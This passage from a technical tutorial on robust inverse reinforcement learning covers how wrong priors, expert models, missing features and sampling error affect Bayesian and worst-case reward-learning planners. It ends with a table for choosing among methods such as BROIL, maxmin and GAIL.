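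The model also treats every recorded step as separate evidence. If an expert takes the detour in the original building out of habit, recording it a second time raises the probability that gravel is bad from 94% to 99.6% at β = 10, although the second recording adds no new information. Brown and Niekum removed duplicate state–action pairs because frequent pairs could distort the posterior. This helps when experts act out of habit, but it discards information about noisy experts. In the two-action example, each action would count once, so the best estimate of the loss would be 0.

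A wrong prior affects the average and the tail differently. In one of Javed and colleagues' navigation tasks, crossing a grey region changes the reward by an unknown amount:

| Change in reward | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The printed formula subtracts this amount, but in the explanation and the results, a positive number is a bonus. The average is 5, so a risk-neutral robot has a reason to cross. If the true probability of −500 is 6% and that of 0 is 19%, the average falls to 0 and the robot no longer has that reason. The CVaR at the α of 0.96 used in the test is −500 in both cases, so a planner that uses only the tail makes the same choice in both.

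CVaR gives no protection against a disaster that the designer leaves out of the prior. If the prior assigns the 5% probability to 0 instead of −500, the average rises to 30 and the CVaR to −40. A worst-case planner with a lower limit of −40 would also miss the disaster.

Errors in the model of the expert affect both approaches. Suppose the expert doesn't discount future rewards, and gravel has a weight of −0.05. In the original building, the detour earns 1 and the straight route 0.95, so the expert takes the detour. A learner that assumes the expert is perfect and uses a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the gravel weight is −0.171 or lower, so its reward set excludes the true weight. The softmax posterior shifts in the same wrong direction. Setting ε to 0.11 would have been a simple safeguard for the reward set here, because it would have kept the true weight in.

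Missing features are harder to guard against. Perhaps the expert avoided the gravel only because the noise would have woken someone sleeping beside it. If the feature list contains gravel but not sleeping people, every sampled reward and every reward in the adversary's set accounts for the detour by penalizing gravel. In a building without gravel, the robot drives past sleeping people whatever α or ε it uses. More demonstrations beside the gravel concentrate the posterior further on the wrong explanation.

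Sampling can fail even when the model is right. A set of 20 independent posterior samples has a 36% chance of missing a reward with probability 5%. With 2,000 samples, the chance of missing a reward with probability 0.1% is 14%. Successive MCMC samples are correlated, so 2,000 of them may carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, which would raise the chance of missing that reward to 82%. A chain can also stay near one peak of the posterior and never find another. Starting several chains from different rewards can reveal this. A designer should also score the final policy on fresh samples, since the planner has already fitted the policy to the old ones.

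Checking the posterior against held-out demonstrations can reveal a wrong β or discount factor. If rewards sampled from the posterior predict the expert's choices in those demonstrations badly, the model needs work before anyone relies on the posterior's tail. This check can't validate the prior on a feature that appears in none of the demonstrations.

### Using several priors

For a designer without a good prior, Brown and colleagues suggest robust Bayesian analysis, which examines how conclusions change across a range of reasonable priors. Suppose several people put the probability that gravel is bad at anything from 20% to 80%. The expert's detour is 15.6 times as likely if gravel is bad as if it isn't, so the range narrows to 80% to 98%. For red tiles, which the expert never had a chance to cross, a range of 20% to 80% stays the same. Comparing the ranges before and after the demonstrations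 shows whether a conclusion comes from the evidence or the prior.

The planner can then maximise the lowest BROIL score over the set of priors. If pⱼᵢ is the probability of reward i under the posterior that comes from prior j, the programme is:

maximise t

subject to, for every prior j,

t ≤ λ Σ pⱼᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ) [σⱼ − Σ pⱼᵢzⱼᵢ / (1 − α)]

with zⱼᵢ ≥ σⱼ − ψᵢ, zⱼᵢ ≥ 0 and the usual flow constraints

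This is still a linear programme, with a separate threshold and shortfalls for each prior. With one prior, it is ordinary BROIL. If the set of priors contains every distribution over the sampled rewards, it becomes the maxmin programme, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst reward. The designer can also choose a set between these two extremes.

In the earlier choice between two routes, suppose the probability of reward 2 is somewhere between 2% and 10%, and the planner maximises the CVaR of its own return at α = 0.8. The top route's CVaR is 97 if the probability is 2% and 85 if it is 10%, while the bottom route's is always 90, so the cautious choice is the bottom route. The top route has the higher CVaR when the probability is below 6.7%, so the designer only needs to find out whether the true probability is above or below that figure.

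If the set for the twelve terrains included both the independent and shared priors, the planner would use −10.8 for the direct route and be almost as cautious as a maxmin planner. Using several priors doesn't remove the need for caution when evidence is missing, but it prevents a convenient choice of prior from hiding that need.

Another compromise is to maximise the average return under the posterior, subject to a minimum return under every reward for which the expert is within ε of optimal. The minimum holds even if the posterior is wrong, as long as the expert is within ε of optimal under the true reward. The designer has to set the minimum no higher than the maxmin value, which is the highest minimum that any policy can guarantee.

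### Choosing a method

The experiments favour posterior methods over worst-case methods that ignore the demonstrations. They don't settle the choice between CVaR and a worst-case method that uses a reward set narrowed by the demonstrations, so the table relies partly on the worked examples and each method's assumptions.

| Conditions | Suitable method | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The learner works in the expert's environment and the signs of the features are known | MWAL, or LPAL for large problems | Whether the expert had information that the learner lacks |
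| The environment is new, some losses are irreversible and nobody can defend a probability for them | Maxmin over rewards that leave the expert within ε of optimal | Whether the limits include the worst real loss and whether zero return is meaningful |
| The environment is new and missed opportunities matter as much as losses | Minimax regret over the same set | Whether the rewards are on comparable scales |
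| The expert's reliability is roughly known, the prior is defensible and the states fit in a table | BROIL | How the policy changes with β, and whether the unknown features could be linked |
| The same, but the problem is large and people can compare runs | Bayesian REX with policy-gradient BROIL | Whether the tail contains enough samples, and how to choose λ without the true reward |
| Several priors are reasonable and lead to different policies | The lowest BROIL score over a set of priors | Whether the set includes a prior with linked features |
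| Mistakes are cheap, reversible and quickly noticed | The posterior's average reward | Whether sampling error has given unseen features a positive weight |
| No feature list exists, the expert is good and practice is safe | GAIL | Whether matching the expert is good enough |
| An important feature may be missing | None of these methods alone | Which new demonstrations or sensors would reveal it |
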